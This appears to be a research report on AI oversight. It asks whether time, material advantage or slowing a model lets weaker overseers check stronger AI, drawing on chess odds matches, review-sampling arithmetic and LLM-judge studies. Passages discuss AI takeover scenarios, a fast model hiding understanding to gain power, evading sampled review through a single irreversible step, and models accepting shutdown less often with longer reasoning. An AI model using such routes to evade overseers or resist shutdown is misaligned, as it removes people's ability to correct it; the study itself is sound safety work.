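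The benefit of extra information depends largely on what it describes. In the large projects, models gained nothing from extracts of related code or from knowing only where to make the change. Knowing what the change had to achieve gave 17% to 57% of the full benefit, and models needed both the location and the goal for the rest. The descriptions came from people's correct fixes, so these results show the benefit of ideal information, which an overseer seldom has. We also cannot assume that a model would ask for the right thing. Three of the four models that the researchers questioned asked for feedback at least 95% of the time, and on the short programs they would have done better by choosing at random.

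All this concerns repairing programs with nobody trying to deceive the repairer, and judging another model's work may respond differently to extra time.

### Extra time on the chess clock

Chess engines have been far stronger than people for about two decades, so handicap matches between the two show how much extra resources help a much weaker side. In June 2016 the grandmaster Sergey Erenburg played four games against Komodo, then a leading engine. *Next Komodo vs. GM handicap match* (Kaufman, 2016) gives his rating as 2591. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, hosted the match.

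Copeland's *Komodo Beats Erenburg In Time Odds Match* reports that the chess engine Komodo beat grandmaster Erenburg 3.5 to 0.5 with a thirtieth of his thinking time. Erenburg had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Komodo had 3 minutes plus 1 second. The organisers also ran Komodo on one processor core instead of its usual 24, stopped it from thinking during Erenburg's turns, cut its memorised openings to three moves, took away its endgame tables and gave Erenburg the white pieces in every game.

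A score of half a point from four games corresponds to a deficit of about 340 Elo points, though four games give only a rough estimate. In *Komodo Overwhelms Erenburg In Odds Rematch*, Copeland wrote that less thinking time had not affected the engine's tactical awareness in the match. An engine can examine the next few moves in well under a second, and most human blunders involve those moves.

Having thirty times as long to think helped Erenburg, but not enough to close the gap. Later games give a better idea of the value of extra time because a material handicap brings the two sides closer together. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose developers run versions that start with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook and moved quickly while its human opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds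 a move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a rating of 2321. In blitz games with the same handicap, where leading grandmasters mostly had 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, its rating was 2909.

A player with the longer clock could be almost 600 points weaker and still score evenly against Leela. The longer clock allows about 25 times as much thinking in a 40-move game, so each doubling of time was worth roughly 130 points on average. This figure is rough because the two groups of players were very different.

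The first extra seconds may be worth more than 130 rating points per doubling of time. In a challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. With 3 minutes each and no extra time per move, or an equivalent time limit, strong players did so badly that the organisers added a second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the change gave players almost 40% more time. Leela's rating fell by over 100 points, compared with the roughly 60 expected at 130 points per doubling. Practice may explain some of the difference, since most of the slower games came later. Even with the extra second, only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished with a winning score.

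In *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024), Naphthalin concludes from games in which Leela started without a knight that, for anyone strong enough to beat Leela at that handicap given plenty of time, there must be some "fair time control" at which the two sides are even. A player who would lose even with unlimited time has no fair time control, just as no amount of thinking time is enough for a Hex network whose plateau is too low.

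### Extra pieces

Removing pieces from the stronger side is a closer match for an overseer's material power. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated their rating at about 1100 and played Stockfish 14, an engine rated about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives a player that far behind one chance in 1.3 million. The table shows the results when Stockfish started with pieces missing. The last column adds the 2,449-point gap to the rating lead or deficit that each win rate implies.

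| Stockfish starts without | Games | Share won by titotal | Skill the handicap replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | about 50 | about 2% | about 1,800 points |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | about 2,450 points |
| A queen | 10 | 90% | about 2,800 points |

The samples are small, especially for the bishops, but the differences between handicaps are large. With an extra queen, titotal exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Chess players commonly count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so the game begins at 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. After both sides lose all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 against 18, a 50% advantage. Each exchange also leaves the engine with fewer pieces for setting traps.

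An extra rook helped titotal much less than two extra bishops did, although the usual piece values differ by only one point. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal in effect played the opening against Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the rook could matter, titotal had lost most of the advantage. Similarly, an overseer gains little from a power it can use only after the harm is done.

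A handicap is also worth less to a player who doesn't know how to use it. In remarks quoted by titotal, Kaufman put the value of an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for a player near international master level, about 600 for one rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that starting with one more makes little difference.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. If an extra knight is worth at most a few hundred points to a player rated 1100, an extra rook should not be worth 1,800. The Elo formula may be unreliable across a gap this large, or Stockfish may play badly when it starts with pieces missing.

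### Engines trained to start with fewer pieces

Critics of the experiment objected that Stockfish's developers built it to play normal chess against strong opponents. Positions with a queen missing from the start are unfamiliar to it, and it chooses moves assuming that the opponent will reply well. A player who is far behind should instead look for positions where the opponent is likely to make mistakes.

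*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the second problem. A player who chooses among the three at random is impossible to exploit, but wins no more often against someone who always picks rock than against anyone else.

Leela's developers ran into both problems. They first tried a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker replies. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), play still got worse as they removed more pieces, and with a bishop gone the network seemed to play as if it were still there. They then trained new networks on handicap games. The first learned from games in which Leela, a knight down, faced a program that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum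 post on the project's history, the trained networks are much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. The training both made the positions familiar and taught the engine about human mistakes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The effect on results was large. Komodo Dragon, a successor to Komodo, had played three matches against grandmasters without a knight, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10. Marcogio9 reports that the trained version of Leela, also without a knight, won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. If the opponents had been equally strong, the rise in score from 33% to 83% would be a gain of 400 Elo points. This figure is only a guide, since the engines differed in other ways and the match with Lenderman was unofficial.

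Stronger opponents did no better in faster games. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost a series of blitz games to Leela 14 to 2 despite having an extra knight. He also lost 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, as Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

Kaufman explains part of the improvement with the same arithmetic that helped titotal. Being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, so the side with less material should avoid even exchanges. In an earlier match at knight odds, which he describes in *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo by steering towards blocked positions with few tactical chances. Leela's odds networks instead keep pieces on the board and the position complicated. Accuracy scores measure how closely a player's moves match an engine's. In Jerusalem,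 nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

Training therefore made a missing queen much less of a handicap. By late 2024, Leela without its queen played at a rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on the speed of the game. If Leela is about as strong as Stockfish in normal chess, the opponent's extra queen made up for a skill gap of roughly 850 to 1,550 points, compared with about 2,800 in titotal's games. The comparison mixes rating systems, but that can't explain all of such a large difference.

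A player like titotal needs a bigger handicap. *LeelaPieceOdds*, another forum post, suggests that players rated below 1500 may need Leela to start without its queen and both rooks. The developers' piece values give a similar answer. They count each rook as 4.6 points and each point as about 70 Elo, so removing both rooks as well as the queen lowers Leela's slow-game rating by about another 640, from 2000 to about 1360.

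So the objection overturns titotal's numbers but not the main result, that a trained engine still loses if its handicap is large enough. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its knights and bishops. The reader argues that being better at searching for good moves matters less when there are few moves to search. With only a queen and two rooks, Leela had few ways to cause trouble, and after some exchanges the reader could consider each of them in turn.

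The post compares results from many public games and warns that they probably overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing are more likely to continue. Opponents are also tempted to hurry because Leela replies quickly.

The value of a handicap may also depend on how closely related the players are. In tests described in the forum discussion *13 years of computer chess*, the latest Komodo gave an older version of itself an extra knight and managed only three draws in 404 very fast games. That puts the knight's value at well over 1,000 rating points, compared with about 700 against unrelated engines. This one result from bullet chess is weak evidence that something similar happens with language models, but the question is worth testing because developers may well use older models from the same family as overseers.

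### Where chess differs from oversight

Both chess players can see the whole board, but an overseer may see only part of what a model is doing. Outside chess, titotal thinks hidden information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and the chance of betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. But an overseer's material advantage could be far greater than a queen, since an AI system depends on people for its electricity and computers. An overseer can also veto a model's action, which a chess player cannot do to an opponent's move.

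The rules of chess keep a handicap roughly in place. A player without a queen can regain one only by moving a pawn across the board, in full view. Outside chess, a supervised model might acquire new permissions itself, or its developers might grant them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts that when a model fails at a task, developers will make it smarter and give it more tools, even as it looks more able to escape. Chess players also take turns, whereas a fast model may be able to act many times before its overseer responds.

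The largest difference between chess and oversight is that a chess player knows the opponent is trying to win, while an overseer has to work out whether the supervised model is working against it at all. It is also obvious who has won a chess game, but it may not be obvious whether a model has done good work. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* gives the example of a model doing safety research, where people would need a great deal of time to tell good work from work that the model had learned to make look good. Controlling the model's computers would not help them do this.

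## When the supervised model thinks faster than its overseer

Erenburg had thirty times as long to think as Komodo. The engine could not use that extra time, because the rules of chess kept it from moving until he had replied and the organisers had stopped it from calculating during his turns. By default, neither restriction applies to an AI model at work, so an overseer gets more time than the model only if the overseer can make the model wait.

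### Three meanings of "time to think"

"Time to think" can refer to three different quantities:

- Hours on the clock: how long someone has between facing a decision and having to make it.
- Computation per decision: how much thinking goes into that decision.
- Decisions per hour: how many such decisions come up, or how many someone can make.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026 and since replaced, illustrates the difference between elapsed time and the amount of thinking. It has five effort settings, and *GPT-6 Astra*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, gives results for each. A test task took 3.1 minutes on average at the lowest setting and 19.2 minutes at the highest. The model wrote at nearly the same speed at every setting, between 45 and 49 tokens a second. At the highest setting it wrote about five times as much as at the lowest, and its score rose from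 43 to 57. Delaying the lowest-setting answers by 16 minutes would have taken the same total time without improving them.

Copying a model raises the number of decisions made per hour but not the computation behind each one. Ten copies make ten times as many decisions.

The exchange rate that Jones measured in Hex concerns computation per decision, and whether an overseer can get enough computation depends on whether the overseer is a person or a model. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so GPT-6 Astra writes roughly 2,100 words a minute, while most adults read about 240. A person would need almost nine hours to read what the model writes in one hour. Reading an hour of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 would take longer, since Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* puts its speed at about 62 tokens a second.

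A weaker model can keep up with the model it oversees much better than a person can. In July 2026, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second. If it oversaw GPT-6 Astra, it could write about twenty times as much as Astra in the same time.

### The argument from machine speed

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper on AI systems that only answer questions, considers a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. A two-second pause in a conversation would give it the equivalent of about 33 minutes to think. It could research every reply thoroughly without anyone noticing a delay. According to the paper, this would improve its social skills as well as its scientific work. The paper adds that software can run faster on better hardware, and that developers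 can train it in a skill once and then copy it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* takes the idea to an extreme. Stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. After a month and a half, people on Earth have received about 4.2 million bits, which make up a single picture. The next picture comes ten years later, and by then scientists have a theory good enough to explain it. The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings running our universe as a simulation. People study them between signals, hide how much they understand, and gain the power to act in the senders' world before the senders suspect anything.

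From the first exchange to the end, three days pass for the senders and half a billion years for the people, so the people live about 60 billion times faster. The ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second for the senders.

The senders make the people wait, but the people spend the time thinking. Likewise, blocking a model's actions gives an overseer no time advantage if the model can keep computing, so the overseer has to pause the computation too. This is easy for a single copy of a current language model, which computes only while handling a request, but pausing one copy leaves any others running.

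Yudkowsky's story is not evidence about how a real contest would go. He chose the ratio of speeds and also made the fast side smarter, so we cannot tell how much of its success comes from speed.

The essayist Gwern Branwen is more doubtful about speed alone. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* imagines a sealed room in which a year passes for every day outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it, because most projects soon need a missing part, a test on real users or an answer from another expert. Those steps take as long as ever. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a share p of a project becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

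1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When thinking makes up 90% of a project and becomes 365 times faster, the project as a whole goes only 9.8 times faster.

Gwern does not conclude that speed would be useless to an AI system. Unlike the people in the room, it could use the internet and switch to other work while it waited. But both depend on what its developers allow. An overseer that controls the model's connections and tasks can put it in conditions much closer to those of the sealed room.

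Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has estimated that AI workers would have a speed advantage of more than 50 times over human workers if they took over all the research at an AI company. He gave the estimate in *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, an interview recorded in February 2025. Only a factor of 5 comes from running faster. Working around the clock contributes a factor of 3, better coordination a factor of 2, and switching between more and less capable models another factor of 2.

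A company could match the factor of 3 by having people review work in shifts. The rest is harder to match, and Greenblatt fears that models would produce so much that people would no longer even know what code the company had run. He still thinks control is "very plausible" if the company slows the first stage of automation somewhat, and perhaps even if it doesn't. He is sceptical about controlling models far beyond human ability.

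### Running a capable model slowly

Leong, writing on the forum LessWrong, proposes a much greater slowdown in *Slowed ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The proposal treats intelligence as a product:

total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

A developer could then make a model manageable by slowing its thinking without reducing the quality. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which took Einstein about ten. People could follow the plant's work as it went along.

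Multiplying quality by speed is the weakest part of this. It implies that an overseer with a tenth of the quality can always catch up by thinking ten times as fast, but some of the Hex networks stopped improving even with more search. Leong acknowledges that some gaps may be too wide to close this way, since a chimpanzee with a million years to think might never arrive at relativity.

Leong would like to use hardware that nobody could speed up, such as computers that calculate with DNA. A model on a slowed ordinary computer might still think faster than a person, and could more easily move to faster machines. A reader replied that slowing ordinary computers would be simpler, and Leong agreed that this would be good enough for experiments. Even with DNA computers, Leong expects training would have to start on fast hardware, so the model would be fast at first.

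In 2024 Leong tested how delay affects a model playing StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides build and fight continuously instead of taking turns. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 read text summaries of the game and chose actions against the easiest built-in opponent. The model took 6.15 seconds on average to respond, and Leong added delays in multiples of that time while the game kept running.

| Added delay | Seconds added per response | Games won out of 10 |
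|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 100% | 6.2 | 10 |
| 200% | 12.3 | 9 |
| 300% | 18.5 | 7 |
| 400% | 24.6 | 2 |
| 500% | 30.8 | 0 |

The delays reduced the number of decisions GPT-3.5 made per hour without changing the computation it used for each one. It still produced sensible plans, but too late to carry them out. In one losing game, it correctly identified the attacking troops and the need for more soldiers when it had 12,120 unspent minerals and its army consisted entirely of 32 workers.

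In an earlier comparison against a harder opponent, GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games when the game paused for each response, but none when Leong let the game run in real time.

The fall from ten wins to none is far too large to be luck, but ten games per setting are too few to show exactly where the decline begins. Seven wins out of ten, for example, could come from a true win rate between about 35% and 93%. GPT-3.5 was also an old model even in 2024, and today's models may respond differently to delay.

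Gwern raised a more serious problem in a comment on the results, which is that GPT-3.5 had never learned to play slowly. A fast player can direct individual soldiers, while a player that expects to be slow should build defences that fire without orders and concentrate on its economy. A model that had practised at many speeds might lose much less from the same delay, so the results could make slowed models look safer than they are. Similarly, missing pieces weakened the Leela engine far less once its developers had trained it on handicap games.

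Gwern suggested training players from scratch on a much simpler game, at many speed ratios. Some of the loss would probably remain, because skill doesn't help with an event that begins and ends between two of a player's actions.

Leong answered that this may be true of models whose ability comes mainly from training, but that later reasoning models might realize they were too slow and change their strategy. Leong also expects slowing to affect reasoning models most, because they do so much of their thinking while working on the task. These expectations conflict, because if a model can adapt to delay without practice, delay hurts its performance less. That possibility is a further reason not to read the StarCraft results as evidence of safety.

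Like the chess matches, the test doesn't have the overseer judge the model's work. Leong had hoped to test next whether a weaker, faster model could supervise a stronger, slower one.

In 2026 Leong instead argued for the most extreme version of the idea, in which the overseer has months or years of thinking time between one tiny output and the next. If the model sends one bit at a time, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences for the next 60 bits, or about 10¹⁸, and Leong thinks a fast enough overseer could examine them all. But 60 bits hold fewer than eight characters of ordinary text, and each further bit doubles the number of sequences. A line of 80 characters has more than 10¹⁹² possible sequences, too many for an overseer to examine at any speed. Leong correctly points out that earlier output narrows down what is likely to come next, but the overseer must then rely on its own judgement of what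 is likely, which is weaker than the model's.

### What it costs to check every step

Commercial pressure favours faster models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers can pay double for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. If a model has to wait for its overseer, the company gives up some of the speed that customers will pay for.

Suppose a model takes 100 important steps an hour and a person needs six minutes to check each one, which is enough time to read about 1,400 words once. Checking all 100 steps then takes ten hours of overseer time for every hour the model works.

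If the model takes 36 seconds per step and a reviewer takes six minutes to check one, ten reviewers can keep up, but only if the model can start new steps while earlier ones are under review. If each step depends on approval of the last, the model gets through about nine steps an hour. Adding reviewers then helps only if several can share one check and finish it sooner. Even an infinitely fast model would get through only ten steps an hour. Gwern's essay argues that companies will want to take people out of the process because, as the machine's share of the time shrinks towards zero, the person accounts for nearly all the delay.

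Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains some signs of this. When Claude models worked for business customers and developers, 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

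Watching a model works only if a person can react in time. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People may not understand a short turn before it ends, and most would not read everything in a long one.

Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends choosing the sample after the system has given its answers, so that it cannot behave well only on the ones people will test. If reviewers check a share f of the steps and never make a mistake, their chance of catching at least one of k bad steps is

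1 − (1 − f)^k

Checking a tenth of the steps in the example takes one overseer's full attention. This gives a 10% chance of catching a single bad step, a 41% chance of catching at least one of five, and an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty. If reviewers recognise only half the bad steps they check, the chance of catching at least one of twenty falls to 64%, even with independent mistakes.

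If the model carries on regardless, an average of nine bad steps go through before perfect reviewers catch one. Sampling is worthwhile when the company can undo those nine, because catching one bad step is enough to stop the model and start repairs. It protects poorly against irreversible steps. A model that needs only one such step has a 90% chance of avoiding review, and even if a reviewer picks that step, the review is too late unless it happens before the step takes effect.

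The paper on question-answering systems suggests that a thousand exhaustive tests would give a pretty good estimate of a system's trustworthiness, however many questions people ask it. This is true of the rate of bad answers, since a thousand good answers make it unlikely that more than about 0.3% of all the system's answers are bad. But a system that gives one bad answer in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing every test, and it would give about a thousand bad answers over a million questions. Passing therefore provides little assurance if a single bad answer could do permanent damage.

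Reviewers could instead check every irreversible step in advance and sample the rest. In a sample of almost a million actions, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the model in the example would take an irreversible step about once every 75 minutes, and checking every such step would take less than five minutes of a reviewer's time per hour.

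It is hard to know which steps are irreversible. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified actions one at a time, but several actions may together have an effect that can't be undone, even if each action could be undone on its own. A mistake can also be reversed only while there is still time, and a faster model leaves its overseer less time to do so.

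## Whether overseers judge better when they think longer

An overseer can gain time to examine each step by making the supervised model wait. Extra time helps board game players find better moves, but it may not help an overseer judge another model's work.

With more time, an overseer can reread the work, redo the calculations, look for cases where the result fails, and run tests. For example, in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a small language model two answers to a maths problem that depended on how many factors of 7 there are in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. When the model judged without reasoning first, it preferred the more detailed answer, which contained a counting error. When it reasoned first, it counted the factors itself (one from each of the seven multiples of 7, plus a second from 49, for a total of 8) and chose the right answer.

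Thinking does not supply facts that the overseer lacks. On a medical question in the same tests, the model chose correctly without reasoning, but after reasoning it wrongly settled on an option about tuning forks. A missing concept is worse than a missing fact, because the overseer doesn't know what to look up. For example, many programs store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a sum that grows too large can turn negative. A reviewer who has never heard of this could reread a program for hours without suspecting the line where it happens.

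### Scoring overseers by what their corrections achieve

Most tests of judges compare their verdicts with human labels. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) instead measured whether acting on the verdict helped. In its tests, a worker model handled tasks in the simulated back office of an online shop, such as calculating compensation for late deliveries under a policy with many exceptions. An overseer watched the run. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email to a customer, the overseer could allow the action or replace it with another. It could intervene only once, and it did not know whether the run would otherwise fail.

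To score an intervention, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before that action, carried out the overseer's replacement, and let the same worker continue. They did this five times. They then repeated the procedure with the worker's original action, because a worker that restarts from the same point sometimes succeeds by luck. The score is the difference:

value of the intervention = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

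Canale and Soulis also ran a version in which models saw a whole run afterwards and knew that it had failed. In one such run, the worker had not sent the customer a complete email about the compensation. Seven models rewrote the email, and the worker then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five after the original email, for a score of +80 points. Another model changed the refund just before the email, and the worker then succeeded in none of the five continuations, compared with three in five after the original refund, for a score of −60.

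The live test used 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure. Canale and Soulis deducted 5 points for each intervention, and the five overseers scored as follows:

| Overseer | Net score | Tokens written per decision | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | 5,906 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | 8,660 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | 1,732 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | 1,766 | 8 |
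| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | 1,008 | 3 |

The two best overseers wrote more than three times as much per decision as any of the others. But the five models come from four companies and differ in much more than thinking time, so longer thinking may not be why these two judged better. A random ranking of five models would also match their order by token use at least this well about one time in fifteen.

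Another possible explanation for GPT-6.1 Sol's low score is the way it intervened. On the 62 failing runs, Sol was evidently able to find the mistakes, because its corrections were worth 45.2 points when it saw the whole run afterwards. Its live corrections were worth only 30.6 points. When live, it tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions made the worker read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other overseers. This left the later decision to the worker, which could make the same mistake again. More thinking at each decision might not have changed how Sol intervened.

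The test also differs from supervising a stronger model. The workers were small models making unintentional mistakes, and 41 of the 62 failing runs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so as an overseer it was often checking work by another instance of itself. Its thoroughness would also slow the worker, since generating 8,660 tokens at 50 tokens a second would take nearly three minutes at each decision.

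### Giving the same overseer more time

Experiments that change only one model's thinking time are better evidence. Canale and Soulis did this with two models, though only for diagnosing failures after they happened. Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points when it wrote about 47,600 tokens per diagnosis instead of 3,900. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 40.6 to 45.2 points when it wrote about 3,400 tokens instead of 280, but that difference may be due to chance. Both models wrote about twelve times as many tokens as before, so the same proportional increase can help one overseer a lot and another only a little. At its highest setting, Haiku did about as well as Sol but used 14 times as many tokens.

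Long thinking can also end without a verdict. On 7 of the 62 failed runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached its 64,000-token limit and gave no diagnosis. A live overseer would need a rule for these cases, such as blocking the action until someone else has reviewed it.

How much reasoning helps a judge also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved judgements most in maths and coding, where the judge could check the steps. It helped little on knowledge and safety questions, and sometimes made judgements worse. Larger models had less to gain, since they already judged better without reasoning.

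Other judges soon stopped improving. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of models that judge very long videos, ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at four reasoning levels. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 59.2% when the model went from about 360 tokens to 1,040, but nearly doubling that to 1,950 added only half a point. The difficulty was finding the relevant part of the video. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right 96.5% of the time at their default reasoning level and 96.4% at a low one. Overall accuracy left almost no room for improvement, but the extra reasoning also made no difference on the ambiguous cases, where accuracy was about 64%.

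The most detailed experiment used medical notes. Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, and omissions are a common error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of notes that differed in one missing fact and asked LLM judges to score each note against the transcript. They measured how often the incomplete note got the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. One judge got 57% without reasoning, 64% with a medium amount of reasoning and 67% with a high amount.

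With different instructions, the same increase in reasoning added only about one point, which may be chance. More reasoning also did not help with facts that the note still mentioned elsewhere. When the software left an examination finding out of its proper place but mentioned it in the diagnosis, the judge did no better than guessing.

Changing the task helped more than adding thinking time. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check separately whether each one was in the note. This method reached 79% with no reasoning. A single judge given a ready-made list of facts and a high reasoning level reached 70% and cost about three times as much per note. A question like "does the note record the penicillin allergy?" gives a judge something more definite to look for than "is anything missing?"

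Thinking time and method can also reinforce each other. Fox and colleagues tested instructions that told a single judge to make the list and check each fact within one answer. Without reasoning, the judge flagged about 10% of the incomplete notes and about 10% of the complete ones, so its flags did almost nothing to distinguish them. With a high reasoning level, the majority verdict of three runs flagged 32% of the incomplete notes and 2% of the complete ones. The judge needed space to carry out the long procedure in the instructions.

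People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as they caught other errors.

### Tasks on which longer thinking does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models get worse as they think longer, and found several, some of them very easy. In one, the model read that it had an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and had to say how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With irrelevant computer code instead, it fell to about 80%. As OpenAI's o3 reasoned longer, its accuracy stayed about the same with the statements about probability and improved with the code.

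In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades less well. Showing it examples of other students with their actual grades largely corrected this. The third kind of task was logic puzzles. In their longest attempts, models often tested one possibility after another and doubted sound deductions.

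The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked for a particular amount of reasoning, and they also collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The first method is more convincing, because in the second a long answer may be a sign that the model was already going wrong. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the hypothesis that short answers come from a good start, while long ones come from a bad start that the model struggles to recover from. The second method produced the largest drop, with DeepSeek R1 falling from 70% to 30% on the counting questions with five distractions. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so length itself may not have been the cause. Claude Opus 4's drop appeared with both methods.

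Long reasoning can reduce accuracy on ordinary exam questions too, but usually after first raising it by more. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 on hard science questions with different token limits. Its accuracy rose from 41.4% at 2,000 tokens to 55.6% at 10,000, then fell to 53.1% at 16,000. At the highest limit, the model changed right answers to wrong ones almost three times as often as it changed wrong answers to right ones.

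It is unclear how far the problem persists in newer models. The newest models in the study by Gema and colleagues date from spring 2025. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, on problems with distracting material added. Gemini's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the material was closely related to the question but didn't help answer it, and accuracy in such conditions declined as reasoning grew longer. More recent models still gain from thinking on ordinary tests. *Exstill* (2026) cites results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which rose from 67.1% to 76.3% across eight reasoning tests while using about 2.5 times as many tokens. But these gains don't show that the problem has gone away, because the models that Gema and colleagues tested also did well with long reasoning on standard arithmetic tests.

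Thinking longer may be more likely to make weaker overseers worse. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore stray instructions inside a document they are using for reference. Reasoning made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring them, and only larger models benefited. However, Zhang and colleagues found that smaller Qwen3 models had more to gain from reasoning when they compared two answers. The results may differ because these judges had only a question and two answers to read. An overseer searching a long record of a model's actions for one suspicious step has much more material that could distract it.

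Extra thinking may also change how an overseer behaves. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with extensive reasoning, while o3's rate rose slightly and R1's stayed about the same. A company that trusts a model because of tests with short reasoning should therefore repeat those tests at the reasoning length the model will use as an overseer.

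### How a first belief shapes the checking

An overseer usually sees the supervised model's answer before checking it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects human judges. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the first of their two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again, which took about seven minutes per question. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on three of each person's four questions.

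The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. They had some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. After the discussion, they typically multiplied their odds on the model's answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. The half who had first read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

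The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

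After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. In the group without the list, research more than doubled the odds that people gave to the correct answer. Some of this improvement would have happened even without successful checking, because GPT-4 was right three times in four, and a person who simply became more sure of everything it said would also have moved towards the correct answer on average. The increase in confidence did the most harm in the quarter of cases where GPT-4 was wrong and an overseer was needed.

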